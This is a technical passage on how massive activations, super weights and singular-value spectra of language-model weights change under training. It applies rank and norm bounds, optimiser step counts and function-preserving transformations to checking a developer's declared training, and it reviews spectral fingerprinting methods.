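Longer training can also leave the outliers pointing in the same direction. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, estimated this direction from the weights of the layers that create and cancel the massive activations. The directions for LLaMA2-7B, its chat version and three code versions were separated by very small angles, while the direction for LLaMA3-8B was close to 90 degrees from them. The code versions are apparently the CodeLlama models, whose spectral fingerprint had moved more than a third of the way to an unrelated model, so the outlier direction was far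 more stable than the spectrum.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B produce its massive activations. The same three experts produce them in the base model and in three post-trained versions, including a reasoning model. Two other pairs of base and tuned models also kept the same experts. The comparison covers only which experts produce the activations, not how large the activations are.

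It does not separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of post-training either. Su and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which was trained partly with RL. Removing the ten experts responsible for its massive activations lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 97.6% to 4.0%, while removing randomly chosen experts had almost no effect. An RL-trained model can therefore still depend on its outliers, but without a comparison to the base model, this test does not show whether RL left them in place.

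Outlying weights persist partly because training steps are small and the weights are rounded to BF16. Near 0.83, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0039 apart. At the RL learning rate of 0.000003 used earlier, a weight of that size therefore needs about 650 typical steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

A massive activation also depends on many weights of ordinary size, in the gate and up-projections and in earlier attention blocks. Its stability suggests that training counteracts changes to it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this by removing the largest activation from a model with 51 million weights. Further training rebuilt it, even without weight decay.

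However, training did not act specifically on that activation. The team enlarged either the largest activation or the 16 largest together, raising the vector's root mean square by the same amount in each case. Further training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, which suggests the model depends on the overall size of the sink token's vector. In this small model, many dimensions have similarly large values and can replace one another. The result may not hold in larger, fully trained models, where a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest.

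Outliers therefore tend to persist through ordinary training because the model depends on them and, for individual large weights, because the training steps are small. Limits on rank or sparsity don't cause this persistence, so it doesn't rule out a low-rank or sparse update that alters the outliers.

### Training only the outlying weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the few weights that matter most is an efficient way to fine-tune. They used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, with school science questions that had four possible answers, and froze everything except 100 to 8,192 selected weights. In further runs, they also trained each selected weight's immediate neighbours in the matrix. The results below are for OLMo-1B. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 25%.

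| What they trained | Number of trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super-weight positions | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super-weight positions | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super-weight positions and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

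Training on random positions worked, so sparsity alone does not explain the failure, although that control used only one random seed. The team attributes the failure to changing the selected weights independently while the rest of their rows and columns stayed frozen, which broke relationships that the pretrained model relied on. They also argue that the loss has higher curvature at these positions.

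The sizes of the changes support the second point. In about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight can move by roughly 0.04. That is twice the size of a typical entry in the reference matrix, but a fifth of the average magnitude the team reports for super weights, which is 0.2. The super weights changed by 8% on average. Random weights could change far more in relative terms without harming the model, so the output must be unusually sensitive to the super weights. All the runs used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have avoided the collapse.

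It is also unclear how many of the trained positions were super weights. The paper describes the selection both as a ranking by magnitude and as the activation-based method of Yu and colleagues, who list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the trained positions were probably just large weights.

The team also reports that super weights barely changed under LoRA. This is weak evidence that they persist, because the main LoRA runs trained only attention matrices and the super weights are in the down-projections.

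Removing a super weight harms a model, but the model can still work well if the weight's value changes somewhat. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, some amplification slightly improved accuracy.

### Removing outliers from a trained model

Deleting the outliers is very damaging. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy fell from 69% to 37% and perplexity became infinite. Replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing, so the model depends on these values but not on their small variations from text to text. Wang and colleagues instead removed the component of the input that triggers the massive activations, and the model produced random text.

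*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that moderately weakening the attention sinks improved performance, while removing them completely always lowered it.

Models can also learn to work without massive activations if they are trained with a different design from the start. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model whose attention heads had an additional learned key and value, which could receive surplus attention. Massive activations did not form, and the final loss matched that of the standard model. An and colleagues compared five designs and found that a learned factor that scales the attention output prevented outliers, but a fixed bias did not. The factor added less than 0.1% to the parameter count.

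Not every redesign prevents massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 million and 290 million weights a separate, protected channel for computing their answers. The massive activation formed inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation stronger.

The successful redesigns show that language models in general do not need massive activations, but they do not show how much training a finished model would need to work without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained most of their redesigned 7-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens each. Converting an existing model might take less, though the rebuilding that McClendon and colleagues observed suggests that further training with the old design would tend to bring the outliers back.

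### Size as a sign of training length

The 7-billion-weight runs also show how the training recipe affects the largest activation. Each row of the table differs from the baseline in one way.

| Training run | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 100 billion tokens | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Half the learning rate | 2,251 | 10.7 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
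| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounding function instead of normalization | 153 | 10.0 |

Doubling the training length halved the largest activation, but halving the learning rate nearly halved it too. An inspector would therefore need to know the training recipe to infer anything about training length from the largest activation. A model without massive activations may also be fully trained, since both changes to the normalization shrank them without making perplexity worse.

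McClendon and colleagues found that massive activations grow early in training, peak, and then shrink. Stronger weight decay made the peak earlier and lower, and its height was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay. As with the norms, the same activation size can therefore occur at two different training lengths.

The outlier dimensions are more useful for identifying a model's ancestry than for estimating how long it was trained. Three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds had no overlap among their three most extreme dimensions. In one run, these dimensions were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

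In Pythia-410M, the gap between the few leading dimensions and the next largest grew until the end of training, reaching a ratio of about 17, while the ratio of the largest value to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000. The gap could therefore indicate how long a model was trained, but the evidence is limited, and changing a few weights could alter the gap.

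## What it would take to change the statistics of the whole spectrum

A few weights can determine an outlier statistic, but an update needs enough rank and size to move thousands of singular values at once. Interlacing and Mirsky's bound set lower bounds on the rank and size of any update that produces a given change, whatever method or data the developer used.

### Minimum rank and minimum norm

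An update needs a rank of at least p × n to move a share p of the singular values across a threshold. For the reference matrix, the minimum rank is 410 for the 10% example used earlier and 2,048 for half of the values.

The minimum size follows from Mirsky's bound. If the target singular values are τᵢ, in order, then

‖ΔW‖_F ≥ √Σ(τᵢ − σᵢ)².

Zhu, Cong and colleagues prove in *ISO* that an update can reach this minimum by keeping the singular vectors of W = UΣVᵀ and replacing only the singular values. If T is the diagonal matrix of target singular values, the update is U(T − Σ)Vᵀ, and its Frobenius norm equals the distance between the two spectra. The norm alone therefore gives no reason to require a larger update.

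If an update leaves 60% of the singular values above the old median instead of 50%, at least 410 values must have crossed it. In the reference matrix, the nearest 410 lie up to 0.22 below it, and raising them to the median takes an update with a norm of about 2.5, or 3.1% of the matrix's norm. An update that strengthens only those 410 directions changes the fewest values possible and has the smallest possible norm.

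Raising every singular value by 5% requires an update with a norm of at least 0.05 × 81.9 ≈ 4.1, or a root-mean-square change of 0.001 per entry. A 5% rise moves at most 3.1% of the values across any one threshold, so interlacing requires a rank of only about 127. However, the only update that reaches the minimum norm is 0.05W, which has full rank, so an update of lower rank needs a larger norm.

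### From size to training steps

We can convert a norm into a number of steps by assuming that each Adam step moves a weight by about the learning rate, or less if the gradient is noisy. At an RL learning rate of 0.000003, a change of 0.001 per entry then takes at least about 330 steps, all in the same direction. If the steps are in random directions, the distance grows only with the square root of their number, so reaching the same norm takes about 110,000 steps.

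Those 110,000 random steps would reach the required norm but not the target spectrum. A random update with 5% of the base norm raises the singular values by little more than 0.1%. To raise them all by 5%, a random update needs 32% of the base norm, which takes about 4.6 million steps.

The figure of 330 steps is also too low, because the ideal update changes large weights more than small ones, whereas Adam moves them all by similar amounts. If every weight moved away from zero at the same speed, a 5% rise would take about 420 steps.

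Adam's steps can exceed the learning rate, but they can't stay far above it for long. Miahi and Belilovsky derive a maximum step of about 7.3 times the learning rate for the default settings and 1.16 times for settings common in language-model training. A 5% shift therefore takes at least 46 steps with the default settings, or about 290 with the language-model settings. To approach the higher maximum, they had to construct a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones. The step size then peaked at 6.6 times the learning rate and fell back towards the learning rate.

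*ISO* also notes that a spectrum can't move further than the summed lengths of the steps. If each step is about the learning rate and the norm stays roughly constant, this gives a limit for any declared training run:

relative shift ≤ (1/s + λ) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps).

Here s is the root-mean-square size of the entries and λ is the weight decay. For the reference matrix, 1/s = 50. The RL stage in *WildTrace* (2026), a study of the open Olmo 3 model, had 450 steps with four minibatches each and a constant learning rate of 0.000001. If each minibatch produced one optimiser update, the learning rates sum to 0.0018, so the spectrum can have shifted by at most 9%. The RL shifts reported earlier were about 0.01% or less, so the limit can rule out a large discrepancy but predicts the actual shift poorly.

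The learning rate has a large effect. For OLMo 2 7B, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) used 0.0000006 for RL, 0.0001 for SFT and 0.0009 for mid-training, a stage of continued pretraining on selected data. Other SFT recipes use lower rates, such as 0.00001 for the smaller models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) and 0.00002 for Llama-2-7B in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). The table applies these rates to the reference matrix and holds each rate constant. Many runs lower the rate during training, which raises the counts.

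| Stage | Learning rate | Aligned steps to reach a norm of 4.1 | Random steps to reach a norm of 4.1 | Random steps to raise all singular values by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.0000006 | 1,700 | 2.8 million | 110 million |
| RL | 0.000003 | 330 | 110,000 | 4.6 million |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 100 | 10,000 | 410,000 |
| SFT | 0.00002 | 50 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| SFT | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 4,100 |
| Mid-training | 0.0009 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 50 |

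These requirements are hard to meet with RL. A few thousand steps of SFT at a learning rate of 0.0001 would meet them even if the updates had no consistent direction, so the step count gives the inspector little reason to reject the developer's explanation.

A developer can't freely raise the learning rate in RL to train in fewer steps. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), raising it from 0.000001 to 0.00001 made training less stable and lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 30%.

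They also measured how straight each weight's path was by fitting a line to its value over training and computing R², the share of the variation that the line explains. R² was typically about 0.8 in RL, compared with about 0.4 in SFT. A pure random walk gives about 0.44 on average, so the RL weights seem to drift in a consistent direction.

But R² measures how straight a weight's path is, not how fast the weight moves along it. The long RL run in *ISO* moved the weights by roughly 0.5% of their norm in more than 3,000 updates, or 0.0001 per entry in the reference matrix. At 0.000001 per update, the same number of updates in a single direction would have moved each entry by 0.003, 30 times as far. At the observed pace, even a perfectly straight path would take about 30,000 updates to reach 5% of the norm, and hardly any of that movement would change the singular values.

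The SFT stage in *ISO* also differs in that it shrank the singular values. Random steps tend to increase them, so either weight decay or a consistent direction in the gradients must have caused the shrinkage.

### Weight decay alone

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. It can lower all the singular values together but can't raise any of them. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes its timescale as 1/(ηλ) steps, and a 5% reduction takes about a twentieth of that:

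ln(1/0.95)/(ηλ) ≈ 0.051/(ηλ).

With an SFT learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.1, a common default in pretraining, this is about 26,000 steps. At the RL learning rate of 0.000003, it is about 170,000.

Many recipes use less weight decay after pretraining. The SFT recipe for Llama-2-7B mentioned above uses none. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B through several later stages, with no weight decay for SFT and 0.01 for the main RL stages. At 0.01, the RL figure rises to 1.7 million steps.

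The reduction also slows as the norm nears its balance point. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) models this approach as exponential, assuming each gradient step is perpendicular to the weights. In the SFT example, the norm balances at a typical weight of 0.01, half that of the reference matrix, so the 5% reduction takes about 35,000 steps instead of 26,000. Real norms do not follow this model accurately, according to the paper.

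A developer who attributes a uniformly lower spectrum to weight decay can support the claim with the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of steps. If the shrinkage calculated from these values doesn't account for the reduction, the reduction had another cause.

### Merged adapters, longer training and new networks

Merged adapters can reach any rank if they use enough different directions. Moving 10% of the singular values across a threshold takes at least 26 rank-16 adapters, and moving half takes at least 128.

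The strength of the individual directions need not be a problem, because in the example with 410 values the ideal update averages only about 0.13 per direction, far below the level at which scaled-up adapters damaged models. But nobody has shown that ordinary training finds directions so well matched to the bulk. A single rank-16 adapter can't explain the change, and a developer who declares 30 of them has to account for 30 rounds of training.

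Long full-rank training has no rank limit, but it needs enough steps to change the whole spectrum. At a high learning rate, this can take much less compute than pretraining. OLMo 2 1B was pretrained for 1,907,359 steps on about 4 trillion tokens, and its mid-training took 23,852 steps on 50 billion tokens, or 1.25% as many steps. Suppose a run of that length starts at a learning rate of 0.0009, as used for the 7B model, and lowers it steadily to zero, with a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay alone would then reduce the contribution of the starting weights to about a third, and new updates would make up much of the final norm.

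A stage that uses about 1% of pretraining compute can therefore change the norm substantially, and the bounds on rank and size do not exclude it. Under those bounds, however, the developer would have to declare something closer to continued pretraining than to a brief fine-tune. The bounds don't establish whether such a stage could also make the rest of the spectrum look like that of a much longer run.

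Training a new network removes every limit based on the old weights but requires a complete pretraining run. For OLMo 2 1B, this would take 80 times as many tokens as mid-training. Even then, the spectrum may not change, because a large update is necessary for a large change in the spectrum but does not guarantee one. For example, the difference between two independent copies of the reference matrix has a norm of about 116, more than the norm of either, yet their singular values are almost identical.

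### Changes that need no training

The step counts above assume that training produced the change. A function-preserving transformation changes the weights but not the model's outputs, and it takes almost no compute. An inspector therefore has to know which statistics such a transformation can change.

Multiplying a weight matrix W by a rotation or permutation Q does not change its singular values, because QW stretches every input by the same factor as W. The norms, spectrum, stable rank and tail exponent therefore stay the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, uses the fact that RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, commutes with rotations of the residual stream. Such a rotation can be applied throughout the model once the normalisation gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices.

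However, rotations change individual entries. In the earlier example, one entry of 2 raised the reference matrix's kurtosis to 9. A random rotation spreads that entry over many others and brings the kurtosis back to about 3, while the largest singular value stays at 2.82. Outlier dimensions also depend on the choice of coordinates, so singular values are the safer statistic here.

Paired rescalings can change the singular values of single matrices. In an attention head, the value matrix W_v produces a vector for each token, the head takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the output matrix W_o transforms the result. For tokens xₙ with attention weights aₙ, the head's output is

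W_o Σ aₙW_v xₙ = W_oW_v Σ aₙxₙ.

The attention weights do not depend on W_v or W_o. Now replace W_v by CW_v and W_o by W_oC⁻¹, where C is any invertible matrix. The new product is

W_oC⁻¹CW_v = W_oW_v,

so the output is the same for every input, which completes the proof.

With C equal to 1.05 times the identity, every singular value of the value matrix rises by 5% and every singular value of the output matrix falls by about 5%. The update to the value matrix has exactly the minimum norm calculated earlier, but making it requires no training steps. Other choices of C also change scale-free statistics. For example, if W_v is diagonal with entries 2 and 1 and W_o is the identity, a suitable C swaps the two matrices, which raises the stable rank of W_v from 1.25 to 2.

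A verifier should therefore measure the product W_oW_v, which these changes do not alter. The corresponding product for queries and keys is W_qᵀW_k, which determines how strongly tokens attend to each other. Rotating the residual stream rotates both products but preserves their singular values. Zhang and colleagues' *SELF* fingerprint relies on this property for its list of singular values.

The feed-forward block allows fewer changes. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on model compression, points out that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the block's internal values. But the up-projection's outputs enter the product with the gate linearly, so the down-projection can cancel a rescaling of them. The product of the up- and down-projection matrices is the safer measurement here too. For the gate matrix, and any other matrix that follows a normalisation layer, the inspector should first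 multiply in that layer's gains.

### What position encoding rules out

Most current models use rotary position encoding, which limits which changes to the query and key matrices preserve the attention scores. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score for two tokens then contains W_qᵀRW_k, where R depends on the distance between them. Multiplying the query matrix by P and the key matrix by (Pᵀ)⁻¹ replaces R with PᵀR(Pᵀ)⁻¹, which equals R at every distance only if Pᵀ commutes with all these rotations.

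*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, except at some weight values, the only permitted changes to queries and keys besides reordering the heads are a rotation and a scaling within each coordinate pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The values and outputs keep their full freedom, although heads that share a value matrix must also share C.

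Even under this restriction, the scaling can change the raw query matrix's singular values, so the matrix is not a safe statistic. The product W_qᵀW_k stays the same, but it describes the scores only at distance zero. To find out how the head treats distant tokens, one also needs R.

The limits on light updates also carry over to products, in a weaker form. The change in the query-key product is

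W′_qᵀW′_k − W_qᵀW_k = W′_qᵀΔW_k + ΔW_qᵀW_k.

When low-rank updates change both matrices in a product, the rank of the change in the product is at most the sum of the ranks of the two updates. Two rank-16 adapters can change the product by a matrix of rank at most 32, which moves the share of singular values below a threshold by at most 0.78 percentage points for a 4096-wide product. If the inspector measures each head separately, each head's product has at most 128 nonzero singular values, and the same adapters could move a quarter of them. Measuring whole layers gives a tighter limit for low-rank updates than measuring heads separately.

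### Tests on real models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, tested these products in a fingerprinting method called GhostSpec, which compares the leading singular values of the query-key and value-output products layer by layer. They applied scaling and permutation to Llama-2-7b-chat without changing its outputs and compared the result with the original. Similarity fell to 0.26 when computed from the raw attention matrices but was 0.98, the formula's maximum, when computed from the products.

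On 55 pairs of models, the better version of GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no errors. The team chose the decision threshold on the same pairs, but that threshold also correctly classified 12 other pairs from models with about 3 billion and 32 billion weights.

Like the ancestry tests described earlier, GhostSpec is unaffected by uniform rescaling. A verifier measuring the amount of training should therefore keep the raw singular values of the matrix products. The verifier would also need reference values for products, because those for single matrices do not apply.

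A fingerprint that resists rescaling can still change with training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints and found clear drops after extensive fine-tuning for two weight-based methods, including one built from products that do not change under these transformations.

In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026), He, Chen and colleagues compare models using only their gate matrices. They compute the effective rank of the 128 largest singular values in each layer, then average it within eight groups of layers. The similarity between two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight averages. Among 29 pairs, the lowest similarity between models from the same family was 0.97 in the main comparison and 0.91 for compressed or otherwise modified versions.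 The highest similarity between unrelated models was 0.23.

The method was less accurate on a larger set of 120 pairs. With a threshold of 0.9 and 64 singular values per layer, it recognised 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 4.4% of the unrelated ones. The best number of singular values depended on the set of models. This fingerprint ignores scale too, and it uses only a small part of each spectrum.

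Both teams also tried to change a fingerprint deliberately. Wang, Ma and colleagues found it difficult to alter the spectrum much without harming performance, but they tested one model with 1 billion weights and give no figures. In the October study, the changes weakened the match and raised perplexity by roughly 3% to 12%. That test used one model with 7 billion weights, one random seed and changes of at most 3% of the norm.

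### Minimum, difficulty and impossibility

The bounds on rank and norm are mathematical minimums. An update below them can't have produced the change, whatever the developer's skill or budget. The step counts are slightly weaker because they also depend on the optimiser and its settings, which the inspector may know only from the developer's declaration. For a single matrix, the step counts also assume that nobody rescaled it.

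The two tests of deliberate change suggest that large changes to a spectrum are difficult in practice because they tend to make a model worse, at least with the methods the teams tried. The tests don't establish how this loss of performance grows with model size, or whether more training would reduce it. Neither team tried to make a model's whole spectrum match that of a model with a different amount of training.

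Nobody has shown that it is impossible to make a model match a different spectrum. The fixed-spectrum experiment in *ISO* shows that training can improve a model while controlling its spectrum, but the experiment kept the model's own spectrum. Imposing a different one would move the weights by at least the distance between the two spectra, and no published test shows how much of the model's ability would remain.
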